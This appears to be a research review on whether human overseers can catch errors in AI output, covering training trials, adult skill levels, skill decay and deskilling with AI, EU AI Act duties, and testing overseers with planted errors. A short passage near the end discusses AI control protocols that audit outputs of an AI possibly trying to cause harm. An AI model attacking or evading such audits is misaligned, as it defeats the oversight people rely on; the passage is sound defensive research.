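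| Koyuturk and colleagues | Video on avoiding flattery, 60 adults | Video on clear prompts | Not measured, no gain in final accuracy | Not measured |
| Bahner and colleagues | Two missed alarms in practice, 23 students | Warning only | Not measured, but more checking | Not measured |

The evidence is weakest for explanation alone. In Estonia, reading about ChatGPT's faults increased false alarms, and a warning did not prepare most of the spacecraft supervisors for the first missed fault. The strongest evidence that explanation can sometimes work comes from Morrill and Noetel's five-minute text. Employers might keep the lecture short and use it to describe where their particular system tends to go wrong.

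The French workshop is more promising, but it combined a lecture, a discussion and practice, so nobody can tell which part helped. Its pupils saw how the chatbot responded to each prompt, but that is different from having an instructor confirm whether an answer was true. An experimenter did tell the spacecraft trainees which faults they had missed. Without such feedback, a checker who accepts a wrong answer during practice may finish the training more confident in the system than before. The feedback exercises added to the game *Bad News* also suggest that feedback matters.

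Training could combine the most promising parts of these studies by having people practice on a mix of right and wrong output, with several kinds of error, and giving them feedback after each decision. The trainer could also use those decisions to calculate hit rates and false-alarm rates. None of the trials in the table tested this combination.

The trials also leave a gap between the people tested and the people an employer would train. Only the doctors were tested as working professionals, and their trial had no untrained group for comparison. The trials with a comparison group used school pupils, engineering students or online volunteers. A direct way to fill the gap would be to repeat the doctors' trial with both trained and untrained doctors, giving some in each group sound advice and the others partly wrong advice. If the course works, wrong advice should lower the trained doctors'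 scores less than the untrained doctors' scores, and the trained doctors should make just as much use of the sound advice.

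## Do working adults have the reading and number skills, and do workplace courses raise them?

Most of the courses described so far are designed for people who can already read a long document and work with percentages, but many adults find both difficult. In the largest international survey of adult skills, only about one person in eight scores at the levels whose tasks most resemble checking a long report or a statistical claim. Workplace courses can raise the reading scores of people who start low, but the gains are small compared with the existing differences between people. There is hardly any evidence on whether these courses help professionals.

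### What the levels mean

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, interviewed about 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 for the latest round of its Survey of Adult Skills (*Survey of Adult Skills 2023*, 2024). The survey scores reading and numeracy from 0 to 500 and divides each scale into six levels. The table summarises the OECD's description of each level, from *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*, and gives the average share of adults at that level across participating OECD countries.

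| Level (points) | Reading | Share | Numeracy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 (under 176) | Understands sentences and very short paragraphs | 8.9% | Solves one-step problems with whole numbers | 8.6% |
| 1 (176–225) | Finds clearly signposted information on a single page | 17.1% | Uses common fractions and percentages in one or two steps | 16.3% |
| 2 (226–275) | Finds information in longer texts with some distractions | 31.4% | Does several steps of calculation and evaluates simple claims | 30.6% |
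| 3 (276–325) | Compares information for relevance or credibility, even when sources disagree | 30.9% | Combines several sources of data and meets several conditions | 30.6% |
| 4 (326–375) | Works through long, dense texts in which irrelevant details stand out as much as relevant ones | 10.6% | Evaluates many kinds of mathematical information in unfamiliar settings, some of it implicit | 12.2% |
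| 5 (376 and over) | May be able to judge the reliability of unfamiliar sources | 1.1% | Judges whether a data set supports or refutes a claim | 1.7% |

The description of reading at Level 5 is partly a guess, because the test didn't include tasks that hard.

The test's levels are based on probability, so people at every level get some questions right and some wrong. The OECD's *Implications of evolving AI capabilities for employment and education* explains that people at a given level have a 67% chance of solving a problem of that difficulty, with better odds on easier problems and worse odds on harder ones. Across all the reading questions in the previous version of the test, people at Level 2 had a 41% chance of success, compared with 67% at Level 3 and 86% at Level 4.

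Finding the omission in the falls-prevention briefing looks like a Level 4 reading task, because the evaluation is 60 pages long and nothing directs the reader to page 41. About 12% of adults read at Level 4 or above. Comparing two short reports that disagree looks more like Level 3, which about 43% of adults reach.

The wrong rate is harder to assign to a level. Dividing 120 by 800 and 90 by 600 is probably a Level 2 or 3 task for someone who has been told to do it. But the briefing contains no such instruction, and tasks that involve coping with implicit information start only at Level 4, which 14% of adults reach in numeracy. Deciding whether a whole data set supports a conclusion is a Level 5 task.

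These matches are inferences, since the survey doesn't test people on checking AI output. Its questions also specify what to look for, so the shares may overstate how many people would notice a problem unprompted. Scores on such a test also don't measure how often good readers would mistakenly reject sound work.

### People in work, and changes over time

The 2023 shares cover all adults under 66, including students and people without jobs. For workers, the OECD's chapter on AI gives figures from the previous round, which ran from 2011 to 2017. In that round, 70% of workers used reading skills every day at work. Of these daily readers, about 46% were below Level 3, 39% were at Level 3, and 16% were at Level 4 or 5. Half of all workers used numeracy daily, and about 12% of these daily users were at Level 4 or 5. Workers who used these skills every day were therefore not much more likely to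 reach the top levels than adults in general.

Few jobs involve much reading of long texts. Just over half of workers read memos or mail every day, but only 8% read professional journals daily and 8% read books.

Skills have mostly stagnated or declined since then. International Education News' *Do Adults Have the Skills They Need?* (2024) reports that average reading scores rose only in Finland and Denmark, while average numeracy scores rose in eight countries and economies. In both subjects, the scores of the weakest adults fell most. The article gives these counts out of 31 countries and economies, but according to the OECD, only 27 had taken part before. The OECD also reports that reading scores fell more among men than among women.

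Reading skills may have held up better at the top of the scale. In the OECD averages, the share of adults above Level 3 rose from about 10% to 12%, while the share at Level 3 fell from 35% to 31%. The two averages cover different sets of countries, so this is only weak evidence.

Adults' reading skills vary widely between countries, so an employer's location matters. In Finland, 35% of adults read at Level 4 or 5, compared with 2% in Chile and Lithuania.

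### A randomised trial in Canadian hotels

The best test of a workplace course is *UPSKILL* (Gyarmati, Leckie and colleagues, 2014), a trial with 1,420 workers in 88 Canadian firms, mostly hotels. The researchers randomly chose 45 firms to receive training and compared them with the other 43. Most of the workers were housekeepers, front-desk staff, food servers or kitchen staff. Over 85% scored below Level 3 in document use, the skill of finding and using information in forms, tables and similar documents. The skills test had the same 500-point scale and nearly the same level boundaries as the OECD survey.

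Instructors adapted the lessons to each hotel's needs and taught them during working hours. They offered up to 40 hours per person, but managers released staff for only about half of that. People who started received 18 hours on average, and 29% of the training group received none, usually because they had left the hotel or their manager couldn't spare them.

| Change since the start | Training group | Comparison group | Difference |
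|---|---|---|---|
| Document use, first retest (months 1–9) | +12.8 points | +2.2 points | 10.6 |
| Document use, second retest (months 6–18) | +16.4 points | −1.8 points | 18.2 |
| Numeracy, first retest | +10.1 points | +2.2 points | 7.8 |
| Numeracy, second retest | +8.5 points | +5.5 points | 3.0 (could be chance) |
| Share passing a job assessment | +11.2 percentage points | −1.1 percentage points | 12.3 |

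A gain of 18 points is about a third of a level. The numeracy result is weaker, but most of the hotels' courses didn't concentrate on numbers.

Trained workers who took a reading test within six months of enrolling had gained 15.8 points, and those who took one after more than a year had gained 16.1. These scores are little evidence for Gyarmati and colleagues' suggestion that reading skills kept growing after the course because people used them. Nearly all of the increase in the course's effect came from the comparison group, which went from a gain of 3.9 points to a loss of 6.8. The course may have protected people from losing skills, or the untrained workers, who got nothing in return for repeated testing, may have stopped trying.

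The job assessment used observation and interviews to judge whether workers met their industry's standards. The pass rate rose from 60% to 71% in the training group and hardly changed in the comparison group. Gyarmati and colleagues report that up to a year after enrolment, 91% of the training group were still with the same employer, compared with 83% of the comparison group. Average wages didn't change detectably.

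Dropout is the trial's main weakness. Only 684 of the 1,420 workers (48%) took the reading and number tests both before and after the course, and 497 (35%) had both job assessments. The follow-up survey reached about half of the workers, and those it missed tended to be younger and newer to their jobs. People who had left their hotel were presumably harder to find, so the true retention rates could be lower in both groups.

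Gyarmati and colleagues checked whether the survey respondents in the two groups still resembled each other. Of 464 comparisons of their characteristics at the start, 18 showed a statistically significant difference, slightly fewer than chance alone would produce. This is reassuring, but the comparisons can't rule out that workers who got little from the course were less willing to take another test.

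### Small gains in Britain

Alison Wolf and Karen Evans followed a group of British workers for longer, with less encouraging results. The Teaching and Learning Research Programme's briefing *Adult learning in the workplace* (2008) describes 567 learners at 53 workplaces who took publicly funded literacy courses, typically lasting 30 hours. The researchers tested them at the start, a year later and two years later.

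Native English speakers improved very slightly, possibly by chance. People learning English as an additional language improved considerably more, but they had also spent another two years in an English-speaking country. Many individual scores rose or fell sharply between tests. According to the briefing, this may be regression to the mean, in which someone who scores unusually badly one day tends to do better the next time without having learned anything.

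Wolf largely blames how short the courses were. *Workplace literacy schemes are too short to improve skills*, a 2009 news report on the study, notes that schoolchildren receive more than 200 hours of teaching in a term. Yet the Canadian hotel workers improved after 18 hours, so length can't be the whole explanation. Their lessons dealt with their own jobs. Over 40% of the workers were immigrants, whose document-use scores improved more than other workers'.

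The studies may also disagree less than they seem to. The British learners' reading scores stayed level, which would be a small success if similar workers without a course would have lost ground, as the untrained Canadians did. But the British briefing compares learners only with their own earlier scores, so we can't tell whether that would have happened.

### Who takes a course, and who uses it

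Workers who take voluntary courses tend to differ from those who don't. In Britain, many planned courses never ran because too few people enrolled, and the briefing suggests that workers with little confidence in their ability to learn may be less likely to sign up. In Canada, the workers who attended were more often over 45, long-serving and in permanent jobs than those who didn't. An employer who compared attenders with non-attenders could easily mistake the results of these differences for an effect of the teaching. The Canadian researchers avoided this by comparing everyone in the training group, including people who never attended, with everyone in the comparison group.

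A higher test score also doesn't guarantee better work. In the Canadian trial, workers who tended to distrust other people improved in reading but not in job performance. The researchers looked at many subgroups, so some patterns will have appeared by chance, but this one is plausible because a worker who distrusts the people around her may be reluctant to try a new way of doing things.

The British researchers found that people's jobs limited how much they gained from the courses. At a weapons manufacturer, the learner whose literacy improved most in the in-depth sample had been promoted after the course and now read and wrote more at work. Others who returned to the same routines, with hardly any reading or writing, made little or no progress. The promotion may have caused the improvement, or the company may have promoted the most able learner. Either way, an overseer who takes a reading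 course and then spends the day clicking "approve" will have little chance to use what it taught.

Canadian managers at nearly half of the firms with training reported significant reductions in error rates, compared with one in five of the other firms. But those managers knew whether their staff had taken the course. Neither study tested whether workers got better at finding mistakes in someone else's work, which is different from making fewer of their own.

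Other research on workplace courses doesn't fill these gaps. *Literacy and workplace change*, an evaluation of 18 programmes in New Zealand, notes that most writing on workplace literacy relies on opinion surveys or simple questionnaires after a course. An older review published by the Welsh Government found no study that measured learners' gains against a control group and related those gains to changes in outcomes such as earnings. Even in Canada, the government's *Evaluation of the Literacy and Essential Skills Program* recommends exploring a way to measure the skills of people who take its courses.

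### From hotel staff to professionals

The Canadian hotel workers started with an average of 227 points in document use, at the very bottom of Level 2. Gaining a third of a level made a practical difference because it moved some of them closer to what their jobs required. An analyst who has to check a 60-page evaluation probably starts at Level 3 or 4 and needs a different kind of help.

In the trial, training seemed to help less when workers started with higher skills. Among workers who started at Level 1, it raised the share who passed the job assessment by about 15 percentage points. Among those who started in the upper half of Level 2, it had no significant effect, because similar workers without training improved too. Even these workers were far below the level that checking a long report seems to require.

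Professionals may have little left to gain from general reading lessons but may still benefit from a specific technique, such as reading a document from its user's point of view or converting percentages into counts. Trials of those techniques mostly involved students, software developers and other well-educated people, so they are a better guide for professional overseers than the hotel trial, though they provide little evidence about general reading ability.

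### Selecting people or training them

An employer can also look for people who already have the skills. In reading, the gap between the top and bottom tenths of adults averages at least 140 points in the OECD countries, almost eight times the larger of the two gains in document use. If an employer tested ten randomly chosen adults, the best reader among them would, on average, score about 85 points above the population average. (The expected lead of the best of ten is 1.54 standard deviations, and one standard deviation is 55 points.)

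Candidates for a job resemble one another more than random adults do. If their scores varied half as much, the best of ten would score about 42 points above the average candidate, and errors in the test would make the real advantage smaller. That advantage would probably still be more than a short course could add.

Qualifications are a rough substitute for testing someone's skills. Graduates score on average 33 points higher in reading than people whose education ended at upper secondary school, but individuals vary so much that many graduates read less well than many non-graduates.

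Testing can also be cheap. In the Canadian trial, assessing one worker's skills and job performance cost about 225 Canadian dollars, a tenth of the roughly 2,250 dollars per worker that the whole programme cost firms, not counting paid time off. The hotels' managers put the cost of each new hire at about 4,400 dollars, so the cheapest way to select overseers is to choose them from existing staff.

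An employer would do better to select people by testing them on a sample of the actual work, including both right and wrong output, than by giving them a general test of reading or arithmetic. Numeracy was weakly correlated (0.25) with how well Recchia and colleagues' online participants answered questions with a chatbot's help. Taken at face value, this means that the most numerate of ten people would be less than 0.4 standard deviations better than average at that task. Numeracy did predict accuracy in the forecasting tournaments, but neither task is the same as checking AI work.

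People already in a job usually have knowledge that selection on reading scores would ignore. A hospital can't replace its pharmacist with someone who reads better but knows nothing about sedatives. If the pharmacist's reading is weak, the practical options are to teach them a specific checking technique or to add a second checker who reads well and can ask them about the drugs.

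## How long do checking skills last, and does working with AI erode them?

People who learn a checking method on a course may forget it if their work doesn't require it. Experts may get out of practice because an AI system now does the routine work, and beginners who have always worked with AI may never learn the skill. The evidence on forgetting is strong, though little of it concerns checking. The evidence that AI weakens experts' skills comes mainly from one study of colonoscopies, whose result has several other possible explanations. In a small experiment, programmers learned less when they had AI help, but those who used it to understand the code did much better than those who let it do the work.

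### Forgetting what a course taught

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 189 results from 53 articles on how much of a skill people lose when they stop using it. People had lost almost nothing right after training, but after more than a year without practice, their performance had dropped by 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person then performed worse than about 92% of people who had just finished training.

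Skill at mental tasks faded faster than skill at physical ones, and accuracy faded faster than speed. Checking AI output is mental work that depends on accuracy, so both findings suggest that checking skills may fade relatively quickly. But 88% of the results came from laboratory studies, and people lost less of their skill at natural tasks, such as typing, than at artificial ones, such as mazes.

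A newer and much larger meta-analysis, Tatel and Ackerman's *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), used 1,344 results from 457 reports. Without practice, people lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. The analysis covers skills that involve some physical movement, so its figures may not apply to reading a briefing. If they do, a checker who returns to a task after a year could miss many more errors while still working fast, and a manager who saw the speed would not notice the missed errors.

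Suppose a course improved a checker's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d'), so that she caught 70% of errors instead of 50% while still rejecting only 10% of right answers. If she lost half of that gain in d' over 6.5 months, she would catch about 60% of errors.

Skills fade at very different rates. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* reports that health workers' skills in defibrillation and emergency airway management decline four to six months after training, while skill in inserting dialysis catheters lasts for over a year. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, beginners kept about 76% of their gain in speed and 68% of their reduction in errors after a year, although the true figure for errors could be anywhere from 25% to 92%.

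Students who learned to turn probabilities into counts still solved 90% of problems five weeks later, but researchers could no longer detect the benefit of the German source-checking lesson after two weeks. Few of the trials followed anyone for much longer than two months, so nobody knows how much people retain from a checking course after a year.

Arthur and colleagues cite earlier reviews that consider overlearning the most important influence on retention. Overlearning means continuing to practise after first getting a task right, so a course that ends as soon as everyone has found one misleading percentage is probably too short. Arthur and colleagues also found less loss on tests where people had to recognise an answer than on tests where they had to recall it. A multiple-choice refresher could therefore make overseers look better prepared than they are, because at work they have to find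 faults without a list of options.

General reading and number skills seem to last if people use them. *Age and cognitive skills* (Hanushek, Kinne and colleagues, 2025) used German data from the OECD's adult skills survey, in which the same people took the tests twice, three and a half years apart. Average scores rose until people were in their forties, then fell slightly in reading and more in numeracy. At older ages, scores fell only among people who used their skills less than average. The study can't prove that use preserved the skills, because people who find reading harder may also choose to read less. Even so, it gives employers little reason to assume that older overseers' skills are declining.

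### Experts who hand over the routine work

Airlines automated much of their pilots' routine work long before language models existed. Gan and Gan cite a study by Casner and colleagues (2014) in which 16 airline pilots who relied on automation flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of it. The pilots had kept their ability to control an aircraft by hand better than the cognitive skills that manual flight requires. They could mostly still scan the instruments and handle the aircraft, even if they rarely practised, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed.

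Recognising a failed instrument is close to an overseer's job, and the pattern fits Arthur and colleagues' finding that mental skills fade faster than physical ones. But the study of pilots had no comparison group who had always flown without automation, so it can't show how good these pilots would have been without it.

Hand-flying skill can erode too. Gan and Gan also describe Haslbeck and Hoermann's (2016) study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, in which recent flight practice predicted performance on a precise manual approach better than total flying experience did. A long career may therefore be a poor guide to how well an expert can do the work unaided today.

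There is much less evidence about AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected polyps on the doctor's screen. The system was on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unaided work in the three months before and after its introduction.

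The measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), meaning doctors found adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000. The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors were experienced, averaging nearly 28 years since medical school.

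The patients may have changed in other ways, however. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which gave the centres room for more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. If the additional patients were healthier, doctors would have found fewer adenomas even if they had lost no skill.

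The researchers also had no record of withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the instrument out. Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) considers this an important gap in her commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, because a quicker inspection could miss more. She adds that it is unclear whether all the later patients examined without AI had been randomly assigned to that group.

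Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regression to the mean may explain why detection fell most at the centres that started with the highest rates. But that effect alone should have raised the rates at the weaker centres, and rates fell at all four centres.

The bottom row of the table is puzzling if AI improves detection. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the detection rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without it. Yet the Polish doctors found adenomas in fewer patients with AI than they had previously found without it, although after adjustment this difference could be due to chance. The simplest explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas. Another is that the doctors had started to look less carefully, both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues propose that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because the doctors in them had also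 become worse without it. Zhou thinks this is hard to support without examining how each trial was designed.

Even if AI did cause the decline, a change in effort or attention seems a more plausible reason than lack of practice. Lack of practice is unlikely because the doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI in the second period, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused, and they cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during a colonoscopy when AI was helping. The reason matters because refresher training might restore a lost skill but wouldn't necessarily make anyone look harder.

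Without a count of false alarms, the detection rate also can't show whether the doctors got worse at telling adenomas from harmless tissue or just needed stronger signs before acting. Researchers in Norway have since run a prospective trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, to measure both improvement and decline among doctors with different levels of experience.

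### Learning a skill with AI at hand

The best evidence about beginners comes from a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026). *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* describes how they asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. The participants were not new to programming, and more than half had at least seven years of experience. Half of the 52 had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

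The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. That is about 15% of the available points, though Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 17%. The group with AI was not significantly faster on average, mostly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. But everyone with AI finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

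The gap was largest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and diagnose errors in code, and smallest on questions about what a piece of code does. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them. This breakdown by question type was not part of the original plan and comes from one short quiz, but it matters because debugging is the skill that an overseer of AI-written code needs most.

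Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant:

| What people did with the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
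| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The people in the last row let the AI do the writing and still had the highest average score, so delegating a task need not prevent learning. But there were only two of them, and everyone in the study chose their own approach. People curious enough to ask how code works might score well however they used AI. The table is a good source of teaching ideas, but it doesn't show that telling everyone to ask questions would raise their scores.

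The participants took the quiz straight after the tasks, so the experiment measures only what they learned in about an hour. Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses with tools that need fewer instructions than a chat assistant. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) concludes that coding agents, which can carry out a programming task with little supervision, improve productivity but harm understanding.

### Four weeks of judging news with AI

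Press reports on an MIT Media Lab study gave the impression that AI had made people worse at spotting fake news. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind those reports, followed 67 adults through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They discussed the items with a chatbot and judged them again, then judged new items alone.

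The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on the items participants discussed with it. On the new items they then judged alone, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Participants also judged items alone at the start of each session, when they had not used the chatbot for two weeks. But accuracy on those items fell by only 6.8 points, which could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7).

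The larger fall was therefore measured in people who had just finished a long session with a chatbot. They may have been tired or have got used to having the answer supplied, as Rani and colleagues suggest, or they may have been bored. The researchers acknowledge that a group without AI would have helped to explain the result. Without one, the study can't rule out that the items in the last session were harder.

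The decline was almost entirely on fake items. Right after using the chatbot, participants caught fewer fakes but mistook about as many real items for fakes as before, so they were worse at telling the two apart. The start-of-session results show no clear sign that this lasted. They also show no sign of learning, even though over the four weeks 27% of participants became more confident that the AI was teaching them something.

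Some of the conversations may have taught more than others. People whose chatbot asked guiding questions were better at detecting fakes alone, both at the start of a session (a correlation of 0.46) and after using the chatbot (0.29). People whose chatbot tended to give the answer immediately did worse at the start of a session (−0.31). Rani and colleagues tested many patterns, so some of these may be coincidences, and a chatbot may ask different questions of people who already reason well. Still, the results resemble those of Shen and Tamkin, whose participants did best when they used AI to understand the task.

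Neither experiment shows people learning to oversee an AI that makes mistakes. Rani and colleagues removed every item that their AI misjudged, so trusting it was a good strategy and beginners had little reason to learn how to find wrong answers.

### Is reviewing AI work enough practice?

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that overseers don't stay in practice by overseeing AI. It gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI and gradually loses the instinct for spotting a missing clause, because that instinct comes from drafting. The article has no measurements of such lawyers, but the argument is plausible.

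The programming experiment gives this idea some support. The people with AI scored lower on every type of question, but the gap was smallest for reading code, which both groups had probably done about equally, and largest for finding faults, which the people with AI had practised less. Someone reviewing mostly correct output also gets little practice at finding faults. If an overseer reviews 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and catches 44% of the errors, as the raters of the teaching videos did, she practises recognising an error 22 times. She mistakes the other 28 for sound work and learns nothing from them unless somebody corrects her.

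Reviewing can also exercise only part of a skill. A colleague will notice that the falls-prevention briefing omits the care homes that dropped out only if they know what a complete account would contain. People have to decide what to include when they write such a briefing, but not when they read a finished one, unless they first list what it should contain.

In practice, people who work with AI may not review more. In a survey reported in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), software developers said that with AI they spent less time stepping through code to see how it runs, reviewed fewer of the changes proposed to shared code, and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. They reported finding and fixing bugs about as much as before, which is evidence against a general loss of practice. But these are the developers' own impressions, and the survey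 didn't test whether their ability to find bugs had changed.

There is some evidence on the other side. In Casner and colleagues' study, pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on the cognitive tasks, so active supervision may preserve some skill, though better pilots may just be more attentive. And the two programmers who questioned the AI's code after it was written were reviewing finished work.

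Reviewing probably maintains a skill only when the reviewer works out an answer independently and later learns whether it was right. This is an inference, because none of these studies compared experts who only reviewed AI output with experts who also did the work themselves. Practice can also come from outside routine work. Gan and Gan cite research in which simulation combined with deliberate practice taught specific medical skills better than traditional clinical training did.

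Employers who want people to practise without AI may also need to supervise them. In an early pilot for the programming experiment, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In a second pilot with stricter instructions, about a quarter of the no-AI group still used it.

### Skills that can be allowed to fade

Losing some skills does little harm. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz, partly because a programmer who forgets the exact syntax of a command can look it up in seconds. They also point out that accounting software freed professionals from raw calculations to concentrate on bookkeeping and tax strategy. An employer who tried to preserve every old skill would lose much of the benefit of automation.

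A skill is worth keeping if someone needs it to tell whether AI output is wrong. Few people need to do long division by hand to check an AI briefing, but they still need to see that 8 billion litres of water a day is far too much for a city of 400,000. A programmer can forget how to write a Trio command but has to understand what it does well enough to notice when it is in the wrong place.

In medicine, the answer may depend on how the AI is used. If a polyp detector were always on and doctors found more adenomas with it than they ever had alone, their unaided detection rate would matter less to patients. The Polish results don't show that improvement. Doctors also need to be able to recognise an adenoma themselves when the detector marks nothing, because otherwise they can't independently tell a healthy bowel from a missed growth.

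## How can an employer test overseers and keep them able to check?

An employer can test overseers by planting errors in AI work that experts have verified, then counting how many errors each person catches and how much good work they reject. European law requires competent overseers for high-risk systems but doesn't require a test like this. Overseers also need practice to stay competent, but an employer with a good automated tool may see that practice as a waste of money.

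### What EU law requires

Three articles of the EU's AI Act deal with the competence of people who work with AI. Article 4 is the broadest, covering every organisation that provides or uses AI systems. It used to require them to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. Since 27 July 2026, under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they only have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy and don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) takes this to mean that employers should document their training but needn't certify anyone's competence.

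Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems. Article 14 requires the provider to supply the system in a way that enables overseers to understand its limitations, detect anomalies and remain aware of automation bias (European Commission, *Article 14*). Article 26 requires the employer to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*).

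The 2026 regulation kept both duties but postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and education, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates hold even if the technical standards aren't ready, so companies shouldn't count on another delay. Many older systems will be exempt, because the rules apply to a system that was already on the market only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

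The health authority in the falls-prevention example would probably have to comply only with Article 4, since summarising an evaluation doesn't clearly fit any of the high-risk uses. But even for high-risk systems, these articles don't specify what share of errors an overseer should catch, how many false alarms are acceptable, or how to measure either. Gan and Gan add that the Act doesn't specify how overseers should stay competent once AI does the routine work. The European Commission has to issue guidelines on both articles, which could fill some of these gaps. Until then, an employer could have attendance certificates for every overseer without knowing whether anyone who attended can find a wrong percentage.

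### Planting errors in verified work

Gan and Gan propose a set of questions that an organisation can answer to find out whether its overseers can check AI work. Nobody has yet validated the set as a standard, but each part uses an established method.

The employer first specifies which error the overseer should notice, such as a briefing leaving out a limitation that could reverse its recommendation. Whether someone can "check AI briefings" is too vague to test. The employer also has to decide what evidence the overseer will have and how long they will have to decide. At the health authority, the colleague might have the original evaluation, an internet connection and an hour.

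Real errors make the best test cases if the employer has enough of them and independent experts agree that they are errors. When real errors are too rare, the employer can have some planted. For example, an expert might verify 200 AI-written briefings against their sources, then remove an important limitation from 100 of them. Software engineers have planted faults in programs since the 1970s to see how well their tests catch them, and nuclear plants simulate abnormal events to test reactor operators.

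The other 100 briefings stay as they are, so that the test also counts false alarms. All 200 should be new to the overseers.

Many overseers will normally work with an automated checker, such as a second AI system that flags suspicious passages. Employers should test them both with and without it, on different cases. In the model that Gan and Gan use, the squared d' values of independent sources of evidence add up, so an employer can calculate the checker's contribution by squaring the two scores and subtracting. Suppose an overseer has a d' of 1.645 alone and 2.993 with the checker. The squares are 2.71 and 8.96, so the checker adds 6.25. If the checker by itself has a d' of 2.5 on the same cases, its square is also 6.25, which means the overseer is making full use of it.

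An overseer who always goes along with the checker would score 2.5 with it, however good she is alone. The checker would then seem to add only 3.54 to her own 2.71. The missing 2.71 would suggest automation bias but not prove it, because the same shortfall can appear when the person and the checker rely on overlapping evidence, or when the checker gives only a pass or fail rather than a graded score. Still, an employer who saw such a gap would know to look at how people use the tool before paying for more training in the subject.

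Scoring the checker on fresh cases from time to time would also reveal a loss of accuracy that comes without any visible fault. This can happen, for instance, when the work has changed since someone last validated the checker, and it would show up as a drop in the checker's d'.

The last part is to repeat the tests later and record how much unaided checking each person has done in between. Job titles and course attendance are poor substitutes for that record.

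### Setting a standard and choosing the number of cases

If an overseer may reject 5% of good work, the d' she needs depends on how many errors she has to catch:

| Errors to catch | Calculation | d' needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 − (−1.6449) | 1.645 |
| 90% | 1.2816 − (−1.6449) | 2.926 |
| 99% | 2.3263 − (−1.6449) | 3.971 |

Catching half of the errors is already a demanding target. The raters of teaching videos had a d' of 1.13, so at 5% false alarms they would have caught only about 30%. Catching 90% takes about 3.4 times as much skill as catching 50%, if skill is measured as Gan and Gan measure it, as the square of d' minus the part that untrained people also have. An overseer with a d' of 1.645 could also catch 90% of errors by lowering her threshold, but she would then reject about 36% of good work.

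The 99% target matters where a single miss could be disastrous. In AI control, where safety researchers assume an AI system may be trying to cause harm, some protocols send a limited number of outputs to trusted people for auditing. Gan and Gan point out that these protocols assume an audit always exposes an attack. They suggest testing this by planting the attacks that researchers already create to test such protocols and measuring how many the auditors catch.

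Small tests are too noisy to enforce any of these standards strictly. With 100 wrong and 100 clean cases, a d' near 1.645 has a standard error of about 0.25, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to 2.1. A test of that size can distinguish someone who catches half of the errors from someone who catches 90%, but it can't support a strict pass mark, because a person whose true skill is exactly at the mark would fail about half the time. If the same person is tested twice, a change in d' of less than about 0.7 could easily be due to chance.

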